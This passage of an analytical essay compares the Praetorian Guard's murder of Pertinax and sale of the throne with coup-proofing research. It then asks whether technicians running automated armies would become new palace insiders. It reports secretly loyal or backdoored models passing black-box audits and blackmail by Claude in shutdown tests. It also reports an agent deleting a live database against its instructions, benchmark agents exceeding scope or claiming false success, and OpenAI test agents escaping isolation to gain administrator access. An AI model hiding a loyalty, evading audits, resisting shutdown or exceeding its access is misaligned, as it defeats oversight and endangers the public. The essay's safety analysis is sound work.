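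On the last night of 192, Laetus, the commander of the Praetorian Guard, and the chamberlain Eclectus had the emperor Commodus killed. According to Herodian, two slaves wrapped the body in bed linen like laundry and carried it out past drunk and dozing guards. The conspirators offered the throne to Pertinax, a respected general, and took him to the guard's camp before he went to the Senate. Pertinax promised each guardsman 12,000 sesterces. The treasury held only a million, enough to pay 83 men, so he auctioned Commodus's statues, horses and furniture to raise the rest.

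Pertinax paid the guards what he had promised, but he also stopped them from looting. Laetus, who had not received what he wanted from the new emperor, began to turn the soldiers against him by executing many of them and pretending that Pertinax had given the orders. On 28 March some 200 guardsmen marched on the palace with drawn swords. Dio thought that Pertinax could probably have killed them with the night guard and cavalry he had at hand, or escaped by shutting the doors. But the porters and other palace freedmen, who also hated him, opened every entrance, and no soldier barred the way.

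Pertinax went out to talk to the intruders, and most of them lowered their eyes and sheathed their swords. Then one man shouted, "The soldiers have sent you this sword," and stabbed him. Only Eclectus defended the emperor, and he died with him.

The guard then sold the throne. According to Dio, Pertinax's father-in-law, Sulpicianus, bid from inside the camp while a rich senator, Didius Julianus, bid from the gate, and soldiers carried the offers back and forth. When the price reached 20,000 sesterces per soldier, Julianus raised it by 5,000 in a single bid, shouting the figure and showing it on his fingers. Herodian says the guards advertised the sale from the walls a day or two after the murder and let Julianus up by ladder. The nineteenth-century historian Barthold Niebuhr doubted that any auction took place. An entry on Julianus published by Perseids counters that Dio was in Rome and attended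 the Senate that same night. Dio does not claim to have watched the bidding, so the detail about Julianus's fingers may be gossip, but Dio and Herodian agree that the guard chose the emperor who promised it the most money.

The payroll therefore worked in the guards' favour even though the emperor controlled the treasury. They could not draw money from it, but they could decide who had access to it and what he had to pay them. Their price had risen from 12,000 to 25,000 sesterces in three months, and according to Herodian, Julianus could not pay it.

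Julianus also fitted the palace with latticed gates and strong doors because he believed that locks would have saved Pertinax. Dio and his fellow senators found this very funny. Better locks would not have helped much, because the porters could still have chosen to open them.

Meanwhile Septimius Severus, who governed Pannonia on the Danube, was marching on Rome with his frontier legions. The guardsmen had grown so used to soft living that the senators laughed at their drill. Severus wrote to them promising that they would come to no harm if they kept the peace and gave up Pertinax's killers. They arrested the killers and told the consul. They did not attack Julianus, but they stopped protecting him, and the Senate condemned him to death. He had reigned for 66 days.

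Severus did not trust the guard either. He invited the men to parade in holiday dress without their weapons, surrounded them with his own troops, and banished them to at least a hundred miles from Rome. He had sent other soldiers ahead to seize the arms in their camp. Then he filled the guard with the best men from his own army. The Praetorians could kill one emperor and sell his throne only because no other army was near enough to stop them.

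### What protection cost

Later rulers tried to prevent such betrayals. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) describes the measures that Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria took to prevent military coups.

One way rulers protect themselves is to set up rival units. Saudi Arabia stationed its regular army near its borders and put much of its National Guard, which recruits from tribes loyal to the royal family, between the army and the capital. Such a parallel force must be strong enough to fight any disloyal troops that reach the palace, though not necessarily to win a civil war, and it must report to the ruler through a separate chain of command. Security agencies watch both the army and one another.

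Rulers also rely on kin but rarely have enough of them. Quinlivan calculated that a community needs more than 70,000 members to supply the 10,000 young men of a single army division. Saddam Hussein's tribe made up about 0.1 percent of Iraq's population, or roughly 20,000 people. He married two of his daughters to important officials and could give relatives the most sensitive posts, but he had to fill the rest of his army from other groups.

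Foreign guards have fewer ties to local factions, which is partly why the Byzantine emperors hired Scandinavians for the Varangian Guard. But Machiavelli distrusted hired captains because a good one would pursue his own greatness and a bad one would lose the war. Rulers can also rotate commanders before any of them builds a personal following, but this often means moving them just as they get to know their troops.

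De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that rival units make coups more likely to fail, mainly because they give some soldiers a reason to resist, but do not reduce the number of attempts. Creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt the following year. In Hamilton College's interview *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, she adds that rival units breed resentment in the regular army and make a coup more likely to become a civil war.

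These precautions often weaken an army. Talmadge (2016) argues in *Different Threats, Different Militaries* that rulers who fear coups punish capable officers, restrict training, centralise command and stop units from sharing information. According to a former war minister's memoirs, cited in *Coups, Coup-Proofing, and Regime Formation in Egypt and Syria*, Egypt's leaders discouraged educated men from enlisting because they were more likely to be political. Yet the army needed such men to operate its new Soviet weapons.

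Scholars disagree about whether a frightened ruler should want incompetent officers. Quinlivan thought that training officers well also teaches them how risky a coup is, so he listed expertise among the protections against coups. Talmadge found that rulers who fear coups often hinder expertise because a skilled army is more dangerous to them. McMahon and Slantchev think it is cheaper to hire a good general and give him fewer troops than to pay for a bad one's waste. Their advice makes sense for a ruler who can measure competence and count troops accurately, but a fearful ruler may not trust his information on either.

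Rulers may be afraid to use their best units. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict*, argues that leaders who fear a coup hesitate to send their guard units against rebels, and that this makes rebellion more likely. In 1980 Saddam Hussein committed his Republican Guard brigade to the battle for the Iranian city of Khorramshahr but sent one of its units back to Baghdad to protect the regime.

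Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, argues that Iraqi forces fought better later in the Iran-Iraq War because Saddam came to see the threats he faced differently and changed how he promoted, trained and commanded his officers. Some rulers can share power with their commanders instead of dividing them. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, find that regimes founded by rebels are unusually durable, and credit the trust that leaders and commanders built while fighting together.

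### How plotters win

Armed men close to the ruler can kill him, but they rule only if the rest of the army accepts them. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Singh (2014) studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, drawing on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. He examined seven attempts in Ghana and the failed Soviet coup of 1991 in detail. He concluded that a coup is a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*), rather than a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, which the more popular side wins.

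An officer in a distant garrison may prefer the old ruler, but his choice will hardly affect who wins. It does affect whether he ends up on the losing side and whether his men have to fight fellow soldiers, so he joins the coup if he thinks it will succeed. Because every other officer reasons the same way, plotters win by convincing the officers that the coup has already succeeded.

Singh therefore thinks that plotters should seize the broadcasting stations and announce that the whole army supports them, rather than explain their grievances. Senior generals succeed more often than junior officers because others are more likely to believe their announcement. In *Seizing Power*, a review of the book, Sutton (2016) notes the simpler explanation that generals also command more troops.

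In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), the historian Danny Orbach accepts much of Singh's theory but doubts that ideology and civilians matter as little as Singh claims. The German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944 told their colleagues that the army was with them, but few believed it once they knew Hitler was alive. In February 1936, Japanese rebels held much of central Tokyo, and some senior officers leaned their way until the emperor ordered the army to suppress them. Both cases partly fit Singh's theory, since each officer could predict what the others would do from their devotion to Hitler or the emperor. But they also show that a ruler's standing can determine in advance which announcements soldiers will believe.

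The plotters in Turkey's failed coup of 2016 broadcast from a major television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. In WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook*, Singh calls this a textbook failure, because plotters must also shut down the channels they are not using. Orbach replies that doing so is nearly impossible in a modern country. If he is right, holding one station is no longer enough, and plotters need either a more convincing story than the ruler's or control of the networks that carry both stories.

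### What made someone a palace insider

People near a ruler drew this kind of power from closeness to him, control of his protection, being hard to replace, and the means to coordinate with others, though few had all four.

Pertinax's freedmen were close enough to open the doors, but Dio says that they attempted no revolt of their own because they had no weapons. The guardsmen controlled the emperor's protection and could withdraw it without attacking him, as they did to Julianus. They were also hard to replace as long as the emperor had no other good troops in Rome. In Emerson's terms, the emperor depended on them until Severus arrived with his own army.

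Coordination mattered most after the ruler was dead. Commodus's killers needed Laetus's authority in the camp to get Pertinax accepted as emperor. The men who killed Pertinax lived together in one walled camp, so they could agree on a price for the throne before anyone outside had organised against them.

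## Would automated forces make a small technical staff the new palace insiders?

The men who killed Pertinax reached him because the porters opened the doors and no soldier stopped them. Armed machines at those doors would have followed their settings. In an automated army or police force, machines do much of the work that soldiers or officers did. A machine carries out an order only if the order comes with valid command credentials, the passwords, keys or tokens that mark it as genuine. Somebody has to issue the credentials, cancel those of officers who leave, and update the software that checks them. On an office network, system administrators do that work.

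No country has an army made mostly of machines, so the evidence consists of arguments, a few experiments and comparisons with older cases.

### Armies that nobody has to persuade

Anyone who wants to seize power with human soldiers has to win them over or, as Singh argued, at least convince them that the coup has already succeeded. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this need. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse an order or warn others. Robots that fully replaced soldiers could obey a single person.

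The three researchers describe several routes to such a coup, including a flawed command structure. In their example, officials rush to buy robot soldiers because a rival power is threatening war, and the head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so the robots obey some illegal orders.

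Another route is a secret loyalty, in which the robots pass every security test but serve somebody outside the chain of command. A third is hacking, in which an attacker disables some machines and takes over others. If most of the machines share software, one flaw may expose them all. The last route, secretly building a private force from scratch, requires no access to the state's own machines.

An administrator could help with any of the first three. The person who decides whose orders the machines follow can change the command structure, and an insider who already has access does not need to break in. The person who sends out updates could include a hidden instruction, as could someone at the manufacturer before the machines reach the army.

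Torges (2026) argues in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that no single hack or illegal order can cause a catastrophe in today's militaries, because soldiers and officers exercise their own judgement in very narrow circumstances. As machines replace them, control can become concentrated at a single point at the top. In the extreme case, one hacker, one insider or one AI system with the wrong goals could subvert a decisive share of the force.

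Some military writers want to go further. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that commanders who make separate decisions at identifiable moments cannot keep up with large numbers of fast machines. It proposes building authority into the system itself, where it would be "encoded, distributed, and executed across the architecture". A commander's authority would then depend on code that few commanders could read.

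However, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and mention senior employees only as one of several other possibilities. A president can openly demand obedient robots and claim a legal right to them, while a technician has to act in secret. A chief executive can also insist on using the company's best models without monitoring. The case for technicians as palace insiders therefore rests on how an automated force would work, and goes beyond what these researchers claim.

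### Who could install a secret loyalty

According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026), *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), by Kwon and colleagues, classifies secret loyalties by how wide a range of situations triggers them and how freely the model chooses its response. At the narrow end, a drone might ignore its commander after receiving a code phrase. At the broad end, a planning system might favour one general whenever it allocated fuel or ammunition, and no single order would be identifiably wrong.

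Kwon and colleagues also cite Grok 4, a model already in public use. It consulted Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Musk's company xAI, which makes the model, called this unintended.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether auditors would notice a deliberate loyalty by training openly available language models to favour a particular politician in narrow circumstances and behave normally otherwise. The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of test conversations meant to set it off. Auditors who questioned the models without knowing which politician to ask about could hardly tell them from the originals, and knowing the name helped only a little. Checking the training data worked better, since a second AI model could pick out doctored examples even when they made up a small share of the data.

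The experiment used fairly small chat models that controlled no weapons, so it provides little evidence about how hard it would be to corrupt an army. But it suggests that an army that tests only the finished machine could miss a loyalty that someone with the training records could find. That person might also be able to delete the records.

In an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson discussed which staff would be best placed to help carry out such a coup. Inside an AI company, Davidson picked the people who run the last stage of training, which gives a model its character and goals. Their ideal accomplices would be the people who test models for hidden aims, but trainers who could read the code of those tests could teach the model to pass them without any accomplices. Inside an army, Davidson thought that staff who handle procurement and set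 up the software would have a better opportunity than officers making decisions in battle. Davidson admitted not knowing exactly how AI companies organise these teams.

A plotter would still face two serious obstacles. First, a model's secret loyalty would have to stay hidden for as long as anyone keeps a copy of the model, because someone may test the copy with better methods five years later. Second, a real automated army would use hundreds of different AI systems on hundreds of kinds of equipment, and other contractors would have reviewed many of these systems. Davidson thought it might be very hard to make all of them secretly loyal to the same plotter.

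A 2026 LessWrong post, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, tries to count the people a secretly loyal model might serve. It lists about 25 high-priority suspects, all senior state officials or leaders of AI companies. Adding every technical insider with access to the training systems, whom the post treats as a lower priority, raises the number to between 500 and 2,000. The list is meant to let defenders test a model for loyalty to each person on it. The post also argues that a researcher acting alone would need a lot of help from AI to install a secret loyalty, and that requests for that help would leave a written record in plain language.

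Testing for each name on the list seems a good idea, but it works less well against technicians than against presidents. A technician might act for an outsider who is not on the list, and some of the people running the tests would probably be on it.

### How many people a robot army needs

In a 2013 online argument, one participant tried to estimate how many people it would take to build a robot army that could subdue the United States. The participant guessed that it would take as many programmers as Microsoft had employees and as many engineers and factory workers as Boeing had, or about 270,000 people. That was 0.22 percent of the 120 million Americans the participant counted as fit for military service. Doubling it to cover maintenance and logistics gave a little over 0.4 percent, which suggested that a tyrant would need help from only about one person in 200.

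Both numbers in the estimate have problems. It compares the staff with everyone who could conceivably fight, although most of those people have no weapons or training. The same staff would equal 9 percent of armed forces of 3 million, or 18 percent after the doubling. The staff figure has no real connection to robots, because it is based on the payrolls of Microsoft and Boeing, which included people who sold office software and built airliners.

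Unmanned machines also need many people to tend them. By the US Air Force's figures from around that time, it took about 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours, and fewer than 100 to support a mission by an F-16 fighter. An F-16 can stay up for only a few hours, so the drone needed fewer people per flying hour. Even so, people had to fuel, arm and launch it, and any of them could refuse. An automated force would remove this check only if machines did the fuelling and arming too.

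In any case, as in the imaginary hospital group, the number that matters is the size of the smallest group that could turn the force or stop it, not the total staff. That group could be five people in an army with a technical staff of 500 or of 50,000. Counting all 270,000 people would be misleading, because no conspiracy could keep a secret among that many, and most of them would have no way to give the finished machines an order.

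### Why technicians might remain servants

Most of the methods rulers have long used to control their guards would work better on technicians. Guards have to train and fight together, so they come to know and trust one another, but a ruler can keep the staff who issue credentials and the staff who send out updates in different cities and forbid them to meet. Administrators' commands leave logs, which a separate team can keep, whereas soldiers can plot in a barracks without leaving a record. Rotating generals weakens an army because they lose touch with their troops, but rotating administrators does not make a drone's software perform worse.

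Forethought recommends similar precautions for the companies that build AI models. Different teams should control different stages of training, and several people should review all the code. Developers should also take a digital fingerprint of each model as soon as training ends and store it in several places, so anyone can check later whether somebody has altered the model.

Technicians also lack the rank that makes soldiers believe a general who announces that the army has changed sides. If the head of the credentials office announced that he now ruled the country, the tax office and the central bank would have little reason to listen. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back, since a country works only if people outside the army cooperate, but adds that very capable AI might replace those people too, making unpopularity matter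 less.

The administrators in the earlier cases showed no interest in ruling. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that seizing power by military force is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. The article is about AI systems that escape control, but its practical advice also applies to technicians. Steckler wants policymakers to concentrate on the damage that poorly controlled military AI could do without overthrowing anyone. Similarly, a technician who disabled a country's air defences during a war could cause a disaster without gaining power.

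It is also easier to stop a force than to direct one. A technician who deletes the officers' credentials can idle the machines but does not gain the ability to govern with them. Stopping a force can still bring down a ruler, because some rulers fall when their guards merely stand aside, as Julianus did. A technician who froze a ruler's drones for an hour could let a general waiting outside with human troops take power. The general would become the ruler, and the technician would have had the same role as Pertinax's porters.

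Technicians would therefore have some of the advantages that made Romans into palace insiders. They would seldom be close to the ruler, though their machines might stand outside his bedroom, and they would control his protection if their settings determined whom the machines obeyed. How hard they were to replace would depend largely on him. A ruler with written procedures and a trained reserve could replace them within a week, but one as tolerant as Childs's managers might be unable to replace them at all.

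The biggest change would be in coordination. The Praetorians had to agree among themselves, but a technician who controlled every credential could move a thousand machines without consulting anyone. He would still have to deal with the other armed forces and the officials, and his lack of rank would put him at a disadvantage with them.

### An invented drone guard

An imaginary ruler replaces the palace guard with 1,000 armed drones. Five officers hold command credentials, and the drones carry out an order only if at least three of them approve it. A technical staff of 22 keeps the force running.

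| Who | How many | What one of them can command alone | What one of them can stop alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | 5 | Nothing, since three must approve | Nothing, since three must refuse |
| Credential staff | 4 | All 1,000 drones, by issuing themselves the officers' credentials | All 1,000 drones |
| Update staff | 6 | All 1,000 drones, by changing the software that checks approvals | All 1,000 drones |
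| Shutdown staff | 2 | Nothing | All 1,000 drones |
| Repair staff | 10 | 100 drones each | 100 drones each |

Under the written rule, nobody can command the drones alone, but in practice ten of the technicians can. Suppose, for illustration, that each person has a 1 percent chance of betraying the ruler in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of the five officers betray the ruler that year is then about one in 100,000, compared with almost 10 percent for at least one of the ten technicians.

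The ruler can reduce this risk by requiring one member of the credential staff and one member of the update staff to jointly approve every change to the credentials or the software. A plot then needs a traitor on each team, and the yearly chance falls to about 0.2 percent. The rule does not cover the two shutdown staff, either of whom can still leave the ruler unprotected.

He might also split the force into ten guards of 100 drones, each with its own servers and its own credential and update staff, so that no technician could command more than a tenth of the force. But a tenth might be enough. Davidson told AXRP that a plotter could succeed with about 10 percent of the machines if the other 90 percent were set to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. In human armies, too, a few battalions have sometimes been enough because nobody else intervened.

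If that is right, splitting the force could make the ruler less safe. He would go from having ten technicians who could each turn the whole force against him to having 100 who could each turn a decisive part of it. The chance of at least one betrayal in a year would rise from almost 10 percent to 63 percent without the joint approval rule, and from about 0.2 percent to 2.3 percent with it.

The division helps only if the other 900 drones fight back. A ruler could program them to do so, but then a false alarm or a forged message might make his own drones attack one another. Rival human units create a similar danger, the greater risk of civil war that De Bruin described.

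### If the police had needed Childs's passwords

The lockout did not protect Childs from the people it had angered. The police could arrest him three days into it because his control of the network gave him no control over whether officers obeyed their sergeants.

Suppose instead that most of the city's police had been robots that took orders only from accounts on a server Childs administered. The chief of police signs a lawful order for Childs's arrest, but Childs deleted the chief's account that morning, so the robots do not carry out the order. Childs has used only his power to withhold access. If he could also command the robots, he could station them around his own house.

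His leverage would have been far greater. The city would have been losing its police service, which people would notice within hours, rather than just the ability to reconfigure a network that still worked. Regaining control would have meant resetting armed machines by hand, perhaps while they were guarding themselves. Above all, the city could not have punished him. Tong had put off a confrontation for fear of slower work, and a police chief would have had much stronger reasons to do the same.

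Childs would probably still have lost, because San Francisco is only a city. California's police and the federal government's agents and soldiers would not have depended on his server, and they could have forced him out as Severus's legions forced out the Praetorians. A technician who locked a whole country out of its automated army and police would face no such outside force, unless the country had deliberately kept one on a separate system.

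How large that separate force must be depends on what the technician can do. If he has only shut the machines down, a few dozen human officers could arrest him. If the machines are fighting for him, arresting him might take an army, or the officers might cut the power to his servers and wait for the drones' batteries to run down. That works only if the machines stop when they lose contact with the server. A wartime commander may want them to keep fighting without contact, because the enemy will be trying to jam their signals. The designers would have to weigh the risk of jamming against the risk that the government could not stop its own machines.

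### Divided command, rival suppliers and machines that refuse

Torges groups the possible safeguards by comparing automated forces with nuclear weapons, which also put enormous force under the control of very few people. Some ensure that the force acts only on genuine orders, mostly through cryptographic authentication. Others limit how much of the force any one person or system can reach. The rest check whether the orders are sound, either by requiring more than one party to approve them or by letting those lower in the chain of command refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

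Torges expects commanders to welcome authentication and limits on reach, because these protect their own control, and to resist any check on their own orders. Yet adding such a check usually requires the commander's consent. If Torges is right, rulers will take care to divide power among their technicians but will be much slower to give up any of their own. Technicians would then be weakest in the states where the ruler was strongest, which would be good for the ruler but not for the citizens.

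Authentication also makes the people who run it more important, since every order depends on the keys they issue. The ceremonies for the internet's root key show that a small group can work under constant observation, but they take place only four times a year, while an army changes its officers' credentials every day.

Forethought suggests two ways to divide command. Each junior officer could control a small group of machines, so that a general could move a large force only by going through human subordinates, as generals do now. Alternatively, a large group of machines could act together but need several people to approve each order, with more approvals for bigger decisions and possibly a court that could veto unlawful orders. The first design brings back some of the people who could refuse an order, but it gives up some of the speed that makes automated forces attractive.

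The United States may be moving towards a more unified structure. A draft Senate authorisation could create a single Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, according to War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy. One commander could control all the robots without keeping all their credentials on one server, but the command's staff would find a shared server cheaper and more convenient.

Buying from several suppliers limits what an insider at any one of them can do. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* adds that a loyalty hidden in one company's model is unlikely to appear in another's, so the models can be used to check each other. This check fails if one plotter gets into every company or if one company pulls far ahead of the rest, which the post considers more likely than not. Forethought warns that buying from several manufacturers offers little protection if they all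 design their robots with the same company's AI. The second supplier must also exist before the crisis, as Ukraine's dependence on Starlink showed.

Davidson has suggested putting AI systems from two companies in each robot, one to operate it and another that can only shut it down. Forethought's report also proposes a remote off-switch that humans control and that does not rely on a neural network. Either device would help against a secretly loyal machine, but it would also give somebody the power to shut off a ruler's entire protection, as the two shutdown staff can in the invented guard. Requiring several people to press the switch would make it harder for a traitor to misuse, but it would also delay a shutdown in an emergency.

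The most ambitious proposal is to build machines that refuse unlawful orders. People have refused such orders before, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) credits human control with helping to prevent a nuclear war. The paper asks whether military AI could allow the same kind of disobedience. It also suggests that countries insist their adversaries keep humans in control of weapons, because enemy soldiers may show compassion that a fully autonomous system would lack.

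A machine would need some way of telling what is unlawful. This is hardest to judge in a constitutional crisis, when it matters most and each side claims that the law supports it. Davidson suggested on AXRP that a machine might predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges acted in good faith. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, worried that law-abiding machines could make a state too stable. The United States began with an illegal revolt. Davidson accepted the point and said that automating an army settles in advance which side it will support if, say, California tries to secede.

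A rule against unlawful orders can restrain a president or a general, but only if the technical staff don't alter it. The machine classifies orders as lawful or unlawful based on its training and updates, so the people who supply these can change how it applies the rule. However, outside experts can test the rule in thousands of invented situations before anyone relies on it, which nobody can do with a soldier's conscience.

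Forethought also suggests a simpler rule, which it calls speculative. Fully autonomous weapons could not fire on the country's own citizens, and only human soldiers could put down a domestic uprising. The rule would not stop a technician from altering the machines, but it would require the state to keep a human force that did not depend on the machines' credentials and could arrest the technician. Those soldiers could also overthrow the government, which is the old guardianship dilemma, but they would first have to persuade one another to do it.

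## Could AI agents take over the administrators' work, and on whom would a ruler then depend?

A ruler who distrusts the technicians behind his drones might try to do without them. The NSA announced such a plan for its own administrators in 2013, but the number of its privileged users rose. AI agents make this more plausible. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions toward a goal and carries them out with software tools, so it can attempt jobs that no fixed script covers, such as finding out why a server has slowed down.

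### How much of the work agents do in 2026

Many companies want agents to do this work, but few have handed it over. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey in which 90 percent of companies wanted to move towards autonomous IT operations within two years. The companies had automated only 19 percent of their IT operations, and 77 percent hesitated to let AI make an operational decision without a person's approval.

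Administrators expected faster change. *AI and Automation Fall Short of Sysadmin Expectations* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a poll of more than 1,000 of them by Action1, which sells software for managing computers. In 2024, 67 percent had predicted that AI would fully automate the installation of updates by 2026, but only 16 percent now report this. Half use AI to analyse logs, where a mistake does less direct harm. More were worried about losing control (58 percent) than about losing their jobs (24 percent).

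Tests of what agents can do give a more favourable picture. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an hour to repair each of 20 broken systems running real or realistic business software. An agent passed only if the service recovered under continuing traffic, the repair lasted, and the agent had changed nothing outside its permitted scope. The best configuration, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting, passed 64.3 percent of the time.

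Across all ten models, 1,948 of 3,000 attempts failed, and in 448 of those failures the agent had changed a setting that the task did not permit it to change. In 55 percent of the runs with usable records, the agent made every change in the reference repair, but only 59 percent of those runs passed. Some agents declared success before the system had recovered, and others kept adjusting it until they undid their own repair.

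Keeping a system running is harder than repairing it once. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) put agents in charge of live applications and introduced about sixty faults in an hour, many of them overlapping. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and the agents almost never finished a repair while the fault was still active. The score probably understates what the best agents can do, because an ordinary hour has far fewer faults and one of the two models tested was the older Kimi K2.5. On an earlier test with one incident at a time, agents fixed up to 78.5 percent of the incidents.

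### The permissions agents receive

AI agents usually work through access controls designed for people. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a common type of access token. The assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every code repository its user can reach. Its task may require only one of these tools.

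Broad access matters more when instructions are vague, as requests to administrators often are. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave agents routine jobs such as deleting old files or rolling back a release, and varied how clearly the request named the target. The agents worked without asking for confirmation. In 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which they acted, depending on the model and tool, they changed the wrong object or did more than the job required. Warnings that a mistake would affect a shared or live system barely made them more cautious. Many of the requests were deliberately unclear, so agents would make these mistakes less often in a workplace where people give precise instructions.

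Human approval is the usual remedy, but Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 percent of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, though Anthropic cites approval fatigue as a reason for letting the agent proceed with fewer prompts. A tired supervisor offers little more protection than a second person under two-person control who approves everything.

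Agents also allow stricter control over access. Companies have traditionally given people permissions by job role, because nobody could reissue a person's access for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so another program can work out the necessary permissions when it assigns the work. An agent repairing the imaginary hospital group's payroll server could then get access only to that server and only for that repair.

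Having a program give each AI agent only the permissions it needs would follow Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege more closely than most human administrators have. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) says that fine-grained permission control for agents "remains uncommon in practice". This arrangement would also put the program that assigns permissions, and whoever maintains it, at the top of the chain of control.

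### AI as an insider

AI models run on the US military's classified networks, including those at Impact Levels 6 and 7, according to a June 2026 memorandum by Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network. The military's AI platform, GenAI.mil, has more than 1.3 million users, and agents that personnel create there may work with the military's most sensitive unclassified data. The memorandum also cites reports that the NSA uses AI models to look for vulnerabilities in networks, which would show the models where those networks are weak.

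Access to data or knowledge of a weakness gives someone less power than an administrator, who can change a system. But the US definition of an insider threat requires only that someone with authorised access uses it, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. The memorandum argues that a model with privileged access therefore poses a risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that of a human employee. The model could leak secrets, sabotage a system or make a careless mistake, and might hide what it had done.

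The rules on insiders mostly do not mention such a model. According to Pistillo and colleagues, a 2017 defence law and a Pentagon instruction refer to "a person", and contractor rules define an insider as "personnel". Agencies vet employees before granting clearance, then keep checking them and monitor what they do on classified networks. The memorandum recommends equivalent checks for models: tests that resemble the job, continuous monitoring, and a written list of behaviours for which a model would lose its access.

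Much of the evidence for deliberate misbehaviour by AI models comes from artificial tests. In one, Anthropic gave Claude control of a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) reports that most of the 16 models in similar tests showed some tendency to blackmail, although Anthropic later reported a rate near zero for a newer model. The trigger resembles job loss, which Keeney and colleagues found to be the most common trigger among human saboteurs. But the researchers built the scenario to provoke a response, and Graves cautions that models may not behave the same way in use as they do in controlled tests.

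The claim that the two risks are indistinguishable is more accurate about the harm than about the remedies. An agency can threaten an employee with prison, but as far as anyone knows, that threat would not deter a model. However, Graves notes that an agency can pause a model, copy it and question the copies in ways that no human officer would permit. Researchers can also translate part of a model's internal activity into words. In one training task, this revealed that a model was considering how to avoid detection while it cheated. Because the translation is only partial, finding no sign of disloyalty would not prove that a model is loyal.

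### A deleted database and a breach at OpenAI

In spring 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, accidentally deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that supplies software to rental businesses, along with its backups. MITSMR Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the disruption lasted more than 30 hours, though the company eventually recovered its data.

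The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless explicitly asked, according to Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. Ji and colleagues add that its task concerned only a test environment. Neither the instructions nor the task limited what it could do, because its access also covered the live data and the backups. A human administrator with the same access could have made the same mistake, and a separate backup administrator would have limited the damage in either case. The agent's speed made its error harder to interrupt. Muneeb Akhter, by contrast, took about an hour to delete 96 databases, which gave his employer at least a small chance to stop him.

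The more serious case happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when the company was testing the hacking abilities of several models with fewer safeguards than it uses for the public. Agents escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. By 19 July they had full administrator access to a cluster of research computers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A security alert that day led to an investigation, and OpenAI began to stop the tests. The company says the incident did not affect customer data or products.

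The agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from OpenAI's own security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call let the test continue. Another team had noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission a month earlier. OpenAI says the people who handled a related problem in early July did not know how significant those observations were. The CIA similarly failed to contain Joshua Schulte after noticing his first offence.

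Nobody had assigned the agents these administrator rights. This weakens the argument that task-based permissions make agents safe, since a system can refuse to issue a credential for a task and still contain other credentials that an agent might find. Stricter permissions would still help, because an agent that starts with less access must gain more to reach administrator rights. The incident is weaker evidence about ordinary use than it may seem, since OpenAI had asked these models to find and exploit security flaws. But they did so on real systems outside their assigned task, so the memorandum's caveat about controlled tests does not cover the case.

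### What a ruler would gain

Suppose a ruler replaces 100 human administrators with AI agents, which ten people instruct and update. Any of the 100 could have refused an order, leaked it or locked him out. If all 100 learned of an illegal order and each had an independent 2 percent chance of refusing or leaking it, the chance that at least one would do so would be 87 percent. With ten people, it would be 18 percent. The change protects the ruler, but it also removes a safeguard for the public, because some of the 100 might have exposed a crime.

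Agents would also remove some ordinary reasons for betrayal. They draw no salary and do not resent a reorganisation the way Davis Lu did. The ruler can keep a record of every command and give each agent access for one task only. It would be much harder for a single agent than it was for Terry Childs to become the only one who understands the network, because any copy of the model could read the same records.

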